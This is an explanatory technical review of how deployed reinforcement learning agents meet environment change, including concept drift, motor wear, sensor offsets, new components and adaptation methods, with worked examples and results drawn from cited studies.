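# Detecting environment change, hardware wear and new components in deployed reinforcement learning agents

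## Reinforcement learning agents and the ways their environment can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers apply it to robots, network equipment, advertising and racing simulators. Most of its methods assume that the rules of the environment stay the same during training and after deployment. But in deployed machines, gears wear, sensors lose their calibration, and technicians add parts that did not exist when training ended. The agent then acts on outdated knowledge, and the standard algorithms have no step that checks for this. Work on the problem comes from reinforcement learning, control engineering and the statistics of data streams, and these fields often use different terms for the same thing.

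### The learning loop and the Markov decision process

At each time step the agent reads the state s of its environment and chooses an action a. The environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a number, the reward r. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Reichhuber and Tomforde, 2022) gives the example of a network router whose control program can set a timeout between 0 and 100 seconds and a buffer size between 1 and 16 kilobytes. The program would read the traffic, set the two parameters, measure how well the data flowed, and try again.

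The usual mathematical form of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the dynamics P, the reward function R and a discount factor γ. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for doing so. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, so that the earlier history adds nothing. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is its rule for choosing actions, and the aim of learning is a policy with the highest expected return:

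G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

Because γ lies between 0 and 1, distant rewards count for less than near ones.

P and R have no time index, which means the environment is stationary. Taking the same action in the same state has the same outcome probabilities today as it will a year from now. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) notes that every finite MDP has at least one deterministic policy that no other policy beats. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that under discounting this best policy need not depend on time. Learning therefore has a fixed target, and an agent that reaches it can stop learning. If P becomes P_t, with different probabilities at each time, the best policy will in general also depend on t, and the agent may never finish learning.

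An environment can be stationary even when things in it move. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The agent sees something different each time, but the environment is stationary because the rule stays the same. If the obstacles start to move two cells at a time, or at random, the dynamics have changed. A stationary environment can also be unpredictable. For example, a gripper that drops one part in twenty is stationary as long as that rate stays the same.

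Most physical agents do not see the state directly. Their sensors give them an observation o with probability x(o | s), which depends on the state s. An MDP with such an observation function is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The observation function can also stay fixed or change.

### Frozen, retrained and still learning

How a change affects an agent depends on what happens to its policy after training. A frozen agent keeps the policy it had when training ended. Gazi and colleagues cite as an example the agent that beat champion human players of the racing simulator Gran Turismo. Its makers trained it entirely in simulation and then ran it as a fixed controller. Gazi and colleagues argue that this worked partly because the states, actions, rewards and dynamics hardly differ from one race to the next, even if the opponents do.

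With periodic retraining, people collect data from one deployment, analyse it offline and release a revised agent. HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that encourages physical activity, has been deployed at least four times, once with sedentary adults in the US Midwest, twice with adults with hypertension in the Northwest, and once with adults with obesity in the Southwest. In clinical trials, designers often have to specify the whole learning algorithm before the trial starts, because changing it partway through would invalidate the results. A redesign then has to wait for the next deployment, even if the need for it arises early in the current one.

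An agent that learns online keeps updating its policy from new experience while in use. In health applications, online learning is often combined with periodic redesign.

An agent can change its behaviour even when its weights are frozen. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents whose parameters stay fixed after training but whose policy, π(a | o, C), also depends on C, a record of recent observations, actions and rewards. Such an agent can change what it does within minutes of a change in its environment. However, C may still hold experience from before the change, which can lead the agent to the wrong action.

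### The assumption of a static problem

Reichhuber and Tomforde note that reinforcement learning typically assumes that the learning problem is static, or that it changes slowly enough for "the evolution of the population" to deal with it. The population here is the set of if-then rules in XCS, a rule-based learner that improves its rules with a genetic algorithm. They name three things that can violate these assumptions in real systems: the integration of novel components, hardware characteristics such as wear, and novel processes in the environment. They conclude that a system needs a way to detect such changes, and that it may have to reconsider what it has already learned when it detects one.

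Their paper is a research agenda that names these cases but doesn't measure how often they occur or how much harm they do. Two decades earlier, Choi, Yeung and Zhang had already observed in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually assume changes are slow enough for online learning to track. They objected that such a learner keeps no memory of earlier dynamics, so it has to start again from scratch if those dynamics return. They also noted that learning is impossible if the changes follow no regularity.

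Much hardware wear is slow, and the weaker assumption allows for slow change. Wear is a counterexample to that assumption only when it ends in a sudden break, or when the agent needs to know that a part is failing and not just compensate for it. New components are a clearer counterexample, because a tool such as a second robot arm is added all at once.

### Concept drift

Statisticians who work on data streams call the thing that the static assumption rules out concept drift. Schlimmer and Granger introduced the term in 1986, according to Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*. For a model that predicts a label y from an input X, Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, define it as a change in the joint distribution of the two between one time and another:

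P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+w}(X, y)

The joint distribution is the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(y | X), how likely each label is given the input. A change in P(y | X) is real drift. If a new strain of a disease appears, the same symptoms come to indicate a different illness, and a model that learned the old relation is wrong. A change in P(X) alone is virtual drift. For example, a weather model trained on autumn data starts to receive winter data. The relation it learned still holds, but its training data included few inputs like the new ones.

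*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) points out a weakness in the definition, which is that whether a sample contains drift can depend on when it was taken. A lift that logs its passengers only at noon may show no drift, even if hourly logs from the same lift would show plenty. The paper therefore treats the time of observation as a variable. A process is then free of drift exactly when the data and the time are statistically independent, meaning that knowing when a reading was taken doesn't help predict its value.

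Drift can also be classified by how it unfolds over time. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another at once, as when a drive belt snaps. In gradual drift, both distributions occur for a while and the new one appears more and more often, as when a loose connector fails once an hour, then once a minute, then permanently. Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, each close to the last, as when friction in a bearing slowly increases. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns. Some writers treat incremental drift as a kind of gradual drift, and Khan and Sadaoui classify the slow degradation of machinery as gradual, although most wear is incremental by the definitions above. Žliobaitė notes that early in gradual drift, the few data points from the new source are easy to mistake for random noise.

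### Which part of the decision process changed

These ideas carry over to an agent if the input is the pair (s, a) and the label is the next state and reward, (s′, r). Real drift is then a change in P(s′, r | s, a), the rules of the environment. Virtual drift is a change in P(s, a), how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. The distinction seems to matter for agents, although Žliobaitė considered it inessential in practice for classifiers. A learning agent changes P(s, a) every time it updates its policy, so a monitor that did not separate the two kinds of drift would raise an alarm at every improvement.

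"The rules of the environment" is still too coarse to guide a repair. Wibowo and colleagues break a single step of interaction into factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

From left to right these are the state (which counts as a separate factor only at the start of an episode), the observation function, the way the policy runs on its hardware, the dynamics and the reward. A distributional shift, in their usage, requires a change in the mechanism behind at least one of the five. The third factor covers cases such as pruning a network or running it at lower numerical precision, where the chosen actions differ although nobody has retrained the policy. Khetarpal and colleagues use a different list, which leaves out the implementation of the policy and takes in the sets of states, actions and observations themselves. For machines in use, the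 following objects matter most:

- The dynamics. The same action in the same state leads somewhere else. A joint with more friction swings less far.
- The reward. The same event earns a different amount, for instance after a plant's owner decides that energy use should count against the robot.
- The observation function. The same state produces a different reading, while the physics stays as it was.
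- The effect of actions. A command keeps its name and does something else, as when a technician swaps two motor cables.
- The sets of states and actions. Situations or commands exist that were absent before, or old ones have gone.

The effect of actions overlaps with the dynamics. Suppose the healthy dynamics are P(s′ | s, u), where u is the effort that reaches the joint. A motor with effectiveness g turns the command a into u = g·a, so the agent now faces P(s′ | s, g·a). At g = 0.8, a command of 10 newton-metres delivers 8. Every transition that involves this motor has changed, but a single number accounts for all the changes, which is a good reason to treat the effect of actions as a separate category. Run and Ding keep it separate because, once commands have different effects, a stored record of past actions describes interventions that the agent can no longer make with the same commands.

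*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) notes that most work concerns changes in dynamics and rewards, and that changes in the observation function have had much less attention. Authors also use the same term differently. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026), "concept drift" refers to changes in the rewards and the available actions. *Reinforcement learning in episodic non-stationary markovian environments* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2004) defines a class of environments in which states and actions may appear and disappear with some regularity.

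Two objects can change at once, and the changes can mask each other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The starting image shows the agent on the left 70 per cent of the time in both periods, so nobody could detect the changes from the starting images alone. Once the agent moves, its mirrored movements can reveal the changes.

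Changes also differ in their cause. Khetarpal and colleagues call a change passive if it happens regardless of what the agent does, active if the agent's actions cause it, and hybrid if it has both kinds of cause. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives robot motors as a hybrid example, since they corrode on their own and also wear according to how vigorously the robot has used them. In the paper's toy example, a robot does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears the motors and lowers the later returns of both gaits by a small factor.

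Suppose the loss is 5 per cent for each day of running. On any given day running still earns a quarter more than walking, so an agent that attributes the damage to bad weather will run every day. Its rewards go 10, 9.5, 9.03 and so on, and by the eleventh day it has collected about 86 in total, against 88 for a robot that walked throughout. The gap grows after that. An agent could detect this decline and still respond badly if it did not identify its own running as the cause.

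### Noise, hidden state and the agent's own learning

Noise is the simplest of several things that can make data look as if the environment has changed when it has not. Žliobaitė does not count a random deviation as drift, because the source of the data is still the same. This definition is clear but of limited help to someone looking at three odd readings in a row. Khan and Sadaoui report a working criterion under which a new pattern counts as drift only after it has remained stable for some time. A detector that follows this rule therefore reports real changes with a delay.

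Hidden state is harder to distinguish from environment change, both conceptually and in the data. If the environment contains a variable that the agent does not observe, the agent's data will appear history-dependent and non-stationary even though the underlying dynamics are fixed, as Gazi and colleagues explain. Conversely, Khetarpal and colleagues show that adding the time t to the state and treating it as unobserved turns an MDP with changing dynamics and rewards into a POMDP with fixed ones. The time-varying transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, t) become fixed probabilities P(ŝ′ | ŝ, a), where ŝ is the pair (s, t). Whether an environment is stationary therefore depends partly on how its state is defined.

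The distinction is still useful because learning depends on whether the hidden variable returns to values it has had before. If it does, the agent can gather experience of each value and learn a single policy, with memory, that covers them all. If it does not, as with time itself, the rewriting is correct but gives the agent no repeated values to learn from. Chandak and colleagues use this point to argue against treating an agent's whole life as one long episode of a giant POMDP, since methods for that setting usually need every state to remain reachable and an agent cannot return to past years.

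The hidden-mode Markov decision process of Choi and colleagues is an intermediate case between hidden state and open-ended change. The environment has a small number of modes, each an ordinary MDP with its own dynamics and rewards over the same states and actions. The agent sees the state but not the mode, which switches with fixed probabilities that the agent's actions do not affect. Their running example is a lift with a morning rush hour, an evening rush hour and a quiet mode, where the controller has to infer the mode from calls and drop-offs. Usually switches are rare and there are far more states than modes, although the model requires neither.

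The structure greatly reduces the number of parameters to estimate. With M modes, N states and K actions, the model has N²MK + M² parameters, while the equivalent POMDP has M²N²K. Choi and colleagues tested it on a roadworks problem in which two traffic lights share one open lane. The problem has eight states, two actions and three traffic modes, so the formulas give 393 parameters for the model and 1,152 for the POMDP. Their learning algorithm became accurate with less data than the general POMDP version and ran much faster. On larger problems, with several hundred states, the general version did not finish in a reasonable time. The model is limited for worn hardware because it assumes the number of modes is known and cannot represent changes that the agent itself causes.

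Finally, the agent's own learning changes its training data. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) describe how this happens even in a stationary environment. A better policy reaches states that the early, random policy never saw. The true value of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from it, changes with the policy. Most algorithms also learn values partly from their own earlier estimates, which keep changing too. Such shifts can impair generalisation. In a test with an image classifier, Igl and colleagues altered the training data for the first 1,000 of 2,500 passes, for instance with wrong labels that they gradually corrected. Final accuracy on the training images hardly suffered, but accuracy on new images remained clearly lower, even after 1,500 passes on clean data.

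Still, the environment has not changed in such cases, so Wibowo and colleagues do not count a policy update as a distributional shift. Their definition compares the two periods under the same policy parameters. In principle, a shift can then be detected by checking whether the same action in the same state leads to different outcomes in the two periods.

The test is less clear-cut when some of the state is hidden. The agent can measure P(o′ | o, a), which averages over the states that could underlie the observation o, weighted by how often the policy visits each one. If a robot with no load sensor learns that carrying two boxes at a time earns more reward, its motors will seem weaker than before, even though the motors and the physics have not changed.

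The running robot differs from this case because its behaviour changed the dynamics themselves, and returning to the old policy would not restore its motors.

### Five hard cases

A hot motor delivers less torque than a cold one, so the effect of the agent's actions seems to change as the motor heats up. If the state includes temperature, the dynamics stay the same, including how effort heats the motor and rest cools it. Temperature is therefore hidden state when the agent doesn't observe it. Its effect reverses by itself within minutes or hours, unlike wear, which is lasting by definition. An agent that retrains on the hot motor learns to push harder and will overshoot when the motor has cooled. It would be better to add a temperature sensor or give the policy some memory of recent effort.

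A worn gear can produce much the same readings over an afternoon. Wear also changes the effect of the agent's actions, gradually and partly because the agent uses the machine. It only increases until somebody fits a new gear, so although the depth of wear could be called a hidden state, the agent cannot return to an earlier stage of wear for more practice. Replacing the gear is a sudden change that roughly restores the old dynamics, so the policy from before the wear may be worth keeping.

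A sensor that slowly loses calibration changes the observation function but not the physics, and the agent may have trouble noticing. Suppose a cart's position follows s′ = s + a and its sensor has acquired a constant offset b, so that o = s + b. Then o′ = s′ + b = o + a, and successive readings obey the same rule as before. A model that predicts the next reading from the last one stays accurate while the cart parks in the wrong place every time. The agent can detect the offset only by comparing its readings with other evidence, such as the reward, a second sensor or contact with a wall. Recalibration reverses the change completely, so the agent doesn't need to relearn anything if somebody identifies the cause.

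A new machine on a factory floor enlarges the set of states and possibly the set of actions. What the agent knew about the old machines may still hold, but it may not if the dynamics change too, for instance because the new machine delivers parts faster than the old line did. The change is sudden and lasts until somebody removes the machine. Of the five cases, this is the only one in which people nearly always know the date of the change, so the agent could receive a signal. Run and Ding treat that as a different problem from inferring a change from outcomes. If another learning agent controls the new machine, a subtler change follows the sudden one. The dynamics that the first agent experiences are an average over the other agent's actions, as Khetarpal and colleagues show for games with several agents, and they keep shifting for as long as the other agent keeps learning.

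Seasonal changes in arrival rates alter the dynamics that a traffic-light controller or a taxi-dispatching agent faces, but definitions differ on whether this is drift. It is drift under the independence criterion of Hinder and colleagues, because the data depend on time. Žliobaitė does not count strictly periodic seasonality as drift, but does count a season whose onset is uncertain, such as the summer peak in ice-cream sales, which begins in a different week each year. If the agent's inputs include the time and date, the regular part of the variation becomes ordinary state. The irregular part, such as a rush hour that starts early because of rain, fits the hidden-mode model well because the modes are few, they recur, and the traffic lights do not cause them. Both parts reverse without any repair, so an agent that discards its winter policy in spring will have to learn it again. A new bridge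 changes the same arrival rates permanently, but in its first week the data may look just like an early rush hour.

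## Why a policy learned for a fixed environment fails in use

The claim that a policy learned for a fixed environment will fail in use rests on four premises:

1. A learned policy is good only under conditions like those of its training.
2. Conditions leave that range while the agent is in use.
3. The resulting loss is large enough to matter.
4. Nothing in a frozen policy corrects the loss.

If all four hold, something outside the policy has to detect the change and respond to it, but each holds only in some cases.

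### Feedback and a weakening motor

A policy can stay good well outside its training conditions if it works by feedback. Take a cart whose position error x changes at each step by the command u times the motor's effectiveness g:

x(t+1) = x(t) + g·u(t)

An agent that trains with a healthy motor (g = 1) learns the policy u = −x, which removes the whole error in one step. With a weaker motor the same policy gives x(t+1) = (1 − g)·x(t), so a fraction 1 − g of the error remains after each step. If the cart starts with an error of 1, its squared errors add up to

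1 + (1 − g)² + (1 − g)⁴ + … = 1 / (g(2 − g))

| Effectiveness g | Error after one step | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.26 |

A motor that has lost 40 per cent of its effect makes the score only 19 per cent worse, because the policy issues a new command at every step based on the remaining error. If g is the ratio of the motor's current effect to its original effect, the score near g = 1 is roughly 1 + (1 − g)² times its original value, so a 10 per cent loss of effect makes it about 1 per cent worse. The error after the first step is a much more sensitive sign of wear, but only for an agent that has a prediction to compare it with. The policy fails if g drops to zero or below, as when a technician reverses the motor's wiring. It also fails if g reaches 2, because each correction then overshoots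 by as much as the error it was meant to correct.

A steady load makes the wear visible sooner. Suppose gravity pushes the cart by 0.5 at every step and the motor accepts commands only between −1 and 1. The error settles at 0.5/g, which is 0.5 for the healthy motor and 0.83 at g = 0.6. The command needed to hold the cart there is as large as the error, so it reaches its limit at g = 0.5. Any weaker motor cannot hold the cart even at full command, and the error grows without limit.

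*Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) simulated overheating motors by weakening the commands of frozen policies and adding noise. Under moderate heating, a policy trained to copy demonstrations still completed a stacking task in 83 per cent of trials, compared with 85 per cent with cool motors. On a threading task, which leaves less room for error, the success rate of the same kind of policy fell from 73 to 41 per cent. Under severe heating, success rates fell to 33 per cent for stacking and 8 per cent for threading.

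Feedback can't remove the error of a biased sensor. If the cart's sensor reads o = x + b, the policy commands u = −(x + b), and the cart settles at x = −b however strong its motor is. The reading there is zero, so the policy makes no further correction. With b = 0.1 and a healthy motor, every further step adds 0.01 to the summed squared error. After 19 steps the offset has added as much error as the 40 per cent loss of motor effect, and the total keeps growing. If the engineers compute the score from the same sensor, it won't show this error.

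A motor that always pushes 0.1 too far also leaves a lasting error under u = −x. Here the sensor does show the error, so a controller that adds up past errors and adjusts its command accordingly would remove it.

### Conditions that changed during use

Cooling plants are a well-documented example of an environment that changes during use. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live experiments in which an agent controlled the chillers of commercial facilities. Mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on the heat exchangers and reduce the chillers' capacity over months to years. The temperature sensors also drift. Maintenance reverses these changes suddenly, because cleaning a heat exchanger immediately raises the chiller's efficiency and recalibrating a sensor shifts its readings all at once. During the experiments, engineers also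 changed the software that passes the agent's decisions to the equipment several times.

The agent collected only about 300 samples a day, so it had little data to relearn from after each change. Comparing versions of its model was also infeasible, because conditions kept changing and each version would have had to run long enough to encounter a variety of them.

On robots, the change can take weeks. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) tested policies on a two-armed robot called ALOHA. Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one task, the robot had to open a pot, put a named vegetable inside and close it again. On the project page, Kim, Finn and Liang report that their policies at first succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, but that performance dropped "quite significantly"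 when they repeated the tests weeks later. They attribute the drop to shifts in the view of the wrist cameras and slight wear in a few joints.

Sagar and Senanayake cite the case as evidence of joint wear alone, but it cannot show this because Kim and colleagues did not separate the two causes. The size of the drop is also uncertain. The best policy scored 51 out of 100 on this task in the published tests, but that score is not comparable with the earlier 90 per cent because it gives points for partial completion and half the trials included unfamiliar bowls as distractors. These policies learned by imitation and not from reward, but hardware changes affect a frozen policy in much the same way whichever method trained it.

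A camera shift alone can make a policy fail much more often. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tests robot policies in simulation while the scene changes. A camera shift at a quarter of the benchmark's full strength cut the success rate of one policy, X-VLA, from 68.2 to 36.0 per cent when it was present from the start, and to 51.7 per cent when it came partway through the task. An average score can also stay level while the agent's behaviour changes a good deal. Another policy, HiMem-WAM, succeeded in 72.5 per cent of cases before mid-task camera shifts were introduced and 72.6 per cent after, but it failed in 66 cases that it had solved before and solved 67 in which it had failed.

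Other robots have run for longer without much loss. *AutoEval* (2025) reports on two robot arms that accept test jobs around the clock. Results for the same policies changed by at most 6 percentage points on any task between tests two months apart. The only ageing the paper mentions is light scratching on a drawer, too faint to show in the policies' camera images. It credits this stability to controllers that limit the effort of the joints and to the models' broad pre-training. The arms also rested for 20 minutes every six hours to let their motors cool. Running a robot gently seems to make a good deal of difference to how soon its conditions leave the training range.

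### The size of the loss

Experiments with deliberate faults give the clearest measurements of this failure. In *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested real two-armed robots on four tasks that require precise grasping or insertion, such as capping a marker pen. They ran 20 episodes per task, each with a different constant offset in the joints. Average success was 88.8 per cent without a fault, 7.5 per cent when the joints moved to positions slightly off the commanded ones, and 5.0 per cent when the joint sensors had the wrong zero point.

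The sensor fault is a real version of the cart's biased sensor. The joint ends up δ away from where it should be, and the sensor subtracts the same δ, so the joint readings look just as they did in training. Only the cameras show that the arm is in the wrong place. The researchers chose the offsets, so the figures are evidence of how little error such tasks tolerate, but they don't measure the effect of a year of ordinary wear.

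In the same experiment, the frozen policy did not correct itself after failed attempts. The robots had up to six attempts per episode and needed only one success, but they still failed in more than nine out of ten episodes, because the policy acts on its current observation and carries nothing over from one attempt to the next.

Milder faults reduce performance less. Sagar and Senanayake had a small physical robot arm try to lift an object 20 times in each of three conditions. It succeeded all 20 times when cool, 15 times with its shoulder motor above 50°C, and 14 times with the wrist hot as well. Heat weakens a motor in much the same way as wear does. With so few trials, the difference between 15 and 14 means little.

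Other agents can cause losses as large as those from faulty hardware. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, trained agents to defend a simulated office network of 13 computers, with zero as the best possible score. A defender trained against an attacker that headed straight for the critical server scored −19.0 against that attacker, but −104.1 against one that tried to take over the whole network on the way.

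Changing only the order in which the attacker and defender moved could sharply lower a policy's score. A defender trained to move first scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when it moved second, while one trained to move second dropped only from −15.8 to −21.0 when it moved first. Because both policies faced the same swap, the size of the change could not have predicted which would lose more.

### How common the assumption is

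McFadden and colleagues also reviewed 66 papers, published between 2018 and 2025, that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. In 23 of them (34.9 per cent), the method did not deal with the changing aspects of its task, and in 13 (19.7 per cent) it dealt with only some. In the other 30 (45.5 per cent), either the method handled these aspects adequately or the task had none. The most common shortcoming was assuming that other actors, such as attackers, always behave in the same way.

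Two reviewers judged each paper independently and resolved ambiguous cases in the paper's favour, so the true number may be higher. But attackers change their methods on purpose, so a fixed environment may be a more reasonable assumption in other fields.

Gazi and colleagues argue that deep reinforcement learning in general, like the Gran Turismo agent, has tended to succeed where the agent can practise extensively and conditions barely change between deployments. Its best-known successes are therefore weak evidence that frozen policies can cope with change, because most of them did not require it.

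### Training over a range of conditions

One objection is that designers can prepare the policy for change in advance. In domain randomisation, they vary physical parameters such as friction, damping and mass between simulated episodes, so that a single policy has to cope with all the variations.

In the cart example, suppose g varies between 0.5 and 1 in training and the policy has the form u = −k·x. Setting k = 4/3 minimizes the worst-case summed squared error, which is then 1.125 at both ends of the range. The original policy's error is 1.33 at g = 0.5 and 1 at g = 1, so the new policy does better with a weak motor but worse with a healthy one. It also tolerates strong motors less well, becoming unstable at g = 1.5 instead of g = 2.

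McFadden and colleagues found a similar trade-off on their network. A defender trained against both attackers scored −40.2 against the direct one and −79.2 against the roaming one. This was better than a defender specialised for the other attacker (−79.0 and −104.1) but worse than one specialised for the attacker it faced (−19.0 and −61.0).

Randomisation helps little where different conditions call for opposite responses. If some motors push 0.1 too far to the left and others 0.1 too far to the right, a cart policy without memory can do no better than ignore both. Zhang and colleagues gave the base policy extra training on data with joint offsets but no record of its own attempts. It recovered only 3 per cent of the lost performance for the motion fault and 12 per cent for the sensor fault, probably for the same reason.

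Domain randomisation brought no average gain in Sagar and Senanayake's overheating simulations. However, they tested their own version of the method, on one kind of policy, under stress that sometimes cut a motor's capacity to a twentieth. Domain randomisation may do better against milder changes.

### Inferring the conditions from recent history

A policy with memory can respond differently to each condition. In rapid motor adaptation, a method for legged robots, the policy first trains in simulation, where it receives information about the true physical conditions as an extra input. A second network then learns to estimate this information from the recent history of the robot's joints. On the real robot, the policy uses the estimate because the true values are unavailable.

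The agent can find the cart motor's effectiveness from one move, because g = (x(t+1) − x(t)) / u(t). It can then command u = −x/g and remove the remaining error on the next step. At g = 0.6, this reduces the summed squared error from 1.19 to 1.16 on the first run, and to 1 on later runs while g stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues obtained much larger gains on their robots. Their method compresses the record of a failed attempt into a short vector that adjusts the policy on the next attempt. After one attempt, it recovered 46 per cent of the performance lost to the motion fault and 49 per cent of that lost to the sensor fault. Combining up to six attempts raised these figures to 80 and 84 per cent. The policy had not seen the test offsets before, but it had trained on offsets of the same kind.

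History-based adaptation can fail even on changes it was designed to handle. In Sagar and Senanayake's simulations, a version modelled on rapid motor adaptation did 4.3 points worse than the unmodified policy. Their own method, which corrects commands using measured temperature, current and voltage, gained 18.3 points.

The main limit is the range of conditions covered in training. A network trained to estimate values of g between 0.5 and 1 has no examples of a reversed motor or an extra arm, so its estimate for these could be anything, and the method gives no warning when this happens. Successful compensation can also delay a repair, because the score stays high while the gearbox gets worse.

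The repair can then cause a failure. Suppose the motor has worn down to g = 0.4 and the agent has learned to command u = −2.5x. If a technician fits a new motor with g = 1, the cart follows x(t+1) = −1.5·x(t), and its error grows by half at every step. An agent that re-estimates g after each move will recover almost at once, but a policy that is retrained once a month will not. A cooling agent faces the same kind of jump when its chiller is cleaned.

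### Rewriting the change as hidden state

The criticism also faces a formal objection. As described earlier, a changing environment becomes a fixed one once time is part of its state. Gazi and colleagues point out that one can even define the state as the agent's entire history, which always restores the Markov property. In principle, the enlarged problem then has a best policy, which includes the right response to a worn motor. Reinforcement learning as a framework can therefore represent change, and the criticism applies only to how people usually use it.

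In practice the enlarged state is far too big. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, there are 40²⁰, or about 10³², possible histories of 20 steps. An agent will hardly ever see the same history twice, so it has to generalise from similar ones. To do that, it needs assumptions about how the environment can change, and the rewriting does not supply them. A designer who includes motor wear as a hidden variable can train a policy that handles motor wear, but there is no particular reason to expect that policy to handle a machine the designer left out.

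Some changes, such as the cart's constant sensor offset, also can't be detected from readings and commands, however long the record. Zhang and colleagues' robots could adapt to their faulty joint sensors only because they also had cameras.

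## Absorbing change by evolution or continual learning, without detecting it

The simplest way to address the failures of a frozen policy is to let the agent keep learning from its rewards. Its knowledge should then eventually reflect a change in the environment, and nobody has to detect the change or find its cause. Reichhuber and Tomforde count this purely passive handling of concept drift among the drawbacks of XCS. How much this matters depends on how quickly a new payoff affects the agent's choices. One can calculate that speed for XCS because its knowledge is a list of readable rules with a few numbers attached.

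### How XCS learns

*XCS for Self-awareness in Autonomous Computing Systems* (Hansmeier, 2023) describes the most common version of the algorithm. The input is a string of bits. Each rule has an action and a condition, a string of the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # matches either bit. Each rule also has a predicted payoff p, an error ε, which is how far the prediction is off on average, and a fitness F, which measures the rule's accuracy relative to other rules for the same situations and action. A count n records how many identical copies of the rule exist, and the total number of copies across all rules may not exceed a maximum N.

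In Hansmeier's example the population has six rules and the current input is 0011:

| Condition | Action | p | ε | F | Matches 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #011 | 01 | 43 | 0.01 | 0.99 | yes |
| 11## | 00 | 32 | 0.13 | 0.09 | no |
| #0## | 11 | 14 | 0.05 | 0.52 | yes |
| 001# | 01 | 27 | 0.24 | 0.03 | yes |
| #0#1 | 11 | 18 | 0.02 | 0.92 | yes |
| 1#01 | 10 | 24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | no |

The four matching rules form the match set. If it contains too few different actions, a step called covering creates a rule for one of the missing actions. The new rule's condition is a copy of the input with some symbols randomly replaced by #. XCS then averages the predictions for each action, weighted by fitness. The averages are 42.5 for action 01 and 16.6 for action 11, so the agent usually takes 01 for its higher predicted reward, but sometimes tries a random action. The two matching rules with action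 01 form the action set, and XCS uses the result to update only those rules.

Let P be the payoff. In a one-step problem P is the reward, and in a longer task it is the reward plus the discounted best prediction for the next situation. The updates for each rule in the action set are:

p ← p + β(P − p)

ε ← ε + β(|P − p| − ε)

κ = 1 if ε < ε₀, otherwise κ = α(ε/ε₀)^(−ν)

F ← F + β(κn / Σκn − F)

The sum runs over the action set. Common settings are a learning rate β of 0.2, an error threshold ε₀ of 1 per cent of the reward range, α = 0.1 and ν = 5. With these settings, the accuracy κ falls steeply as error rises above ε₀, to only 0.003 for a rule with an error of twice ε₀.

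A genetic algorithm supplies new conditions. It runs on exploratory steps, whenever the rules in the action set have gone more than about 25 steps without it. It picks two parents with probability proportional to their fitness, copies them, usually swaps a section of the copies' conditions, and mutates each symbol with about 4 per cent probability. In a process called subsumption, XCS discards an offspring if an accurate and experienced parent already covers everything the offspring would cover, and adds 1 to that parent's count. When the population exceeds N, XCS deletes a copy of a rule from anywhere in the population. It is more likely to delete rules that occur in large action sets and experienced rules with very low fitness.

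General rules match more often, so they have more chances to reproduce, but rules that are too general predict badly and lose fitness. The population therefore tends towards the most general rules that are still accurate.

### What a change in payoff does to the rules

Suppose an experienced rule predicts 1,000 without error and the true payoff drops to 0. After one update, its prediction p is 800 and its error estimate ε is 160. The error threshold ε₀ is 10 for rewards between 0 and 1,000, so the rule's accuracy has already fallen from 1 to about one ten-millionth. The error estimate peaks at 328 after four or five updates and drops below 10 again at the twenty-ninth.

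This collapse does not necessarily lower the rule's fitness, because F is a share of the accuracy in the action set. If the change affects all the rules in the set equally, their shares stay the same, and the old conditions survive with new predictions. But if the payoff changes in only some of the situations that a general rule covers, the rule's payoffs alternate between old and new, and its error never settles. A narrower rule that covers only the unchanged situations keeps its accuracy, so it gets most of the fitness and produces most of the offspring. The genetic algorithm must also find a rule for the changed situations.

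A classifier system can revise its rules' predictions much faster than it can evolve their conditions. Hansmeier cites an older test on a two-class problem in which all classes flipped at once. XCS adapted quickly because it had also kept accurate rules for the wrong actions, and only the predictions needed to change. An earlier kind of classifier system, which favoured rules with high payoffs over accurate ones, had no rules for the previously wrong actions and took considerably longer to evolve them. The time such evolution takes is hard to predict. Richter (2009), in *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, notes that the number of learning cycles depends largely on the task's complexity.

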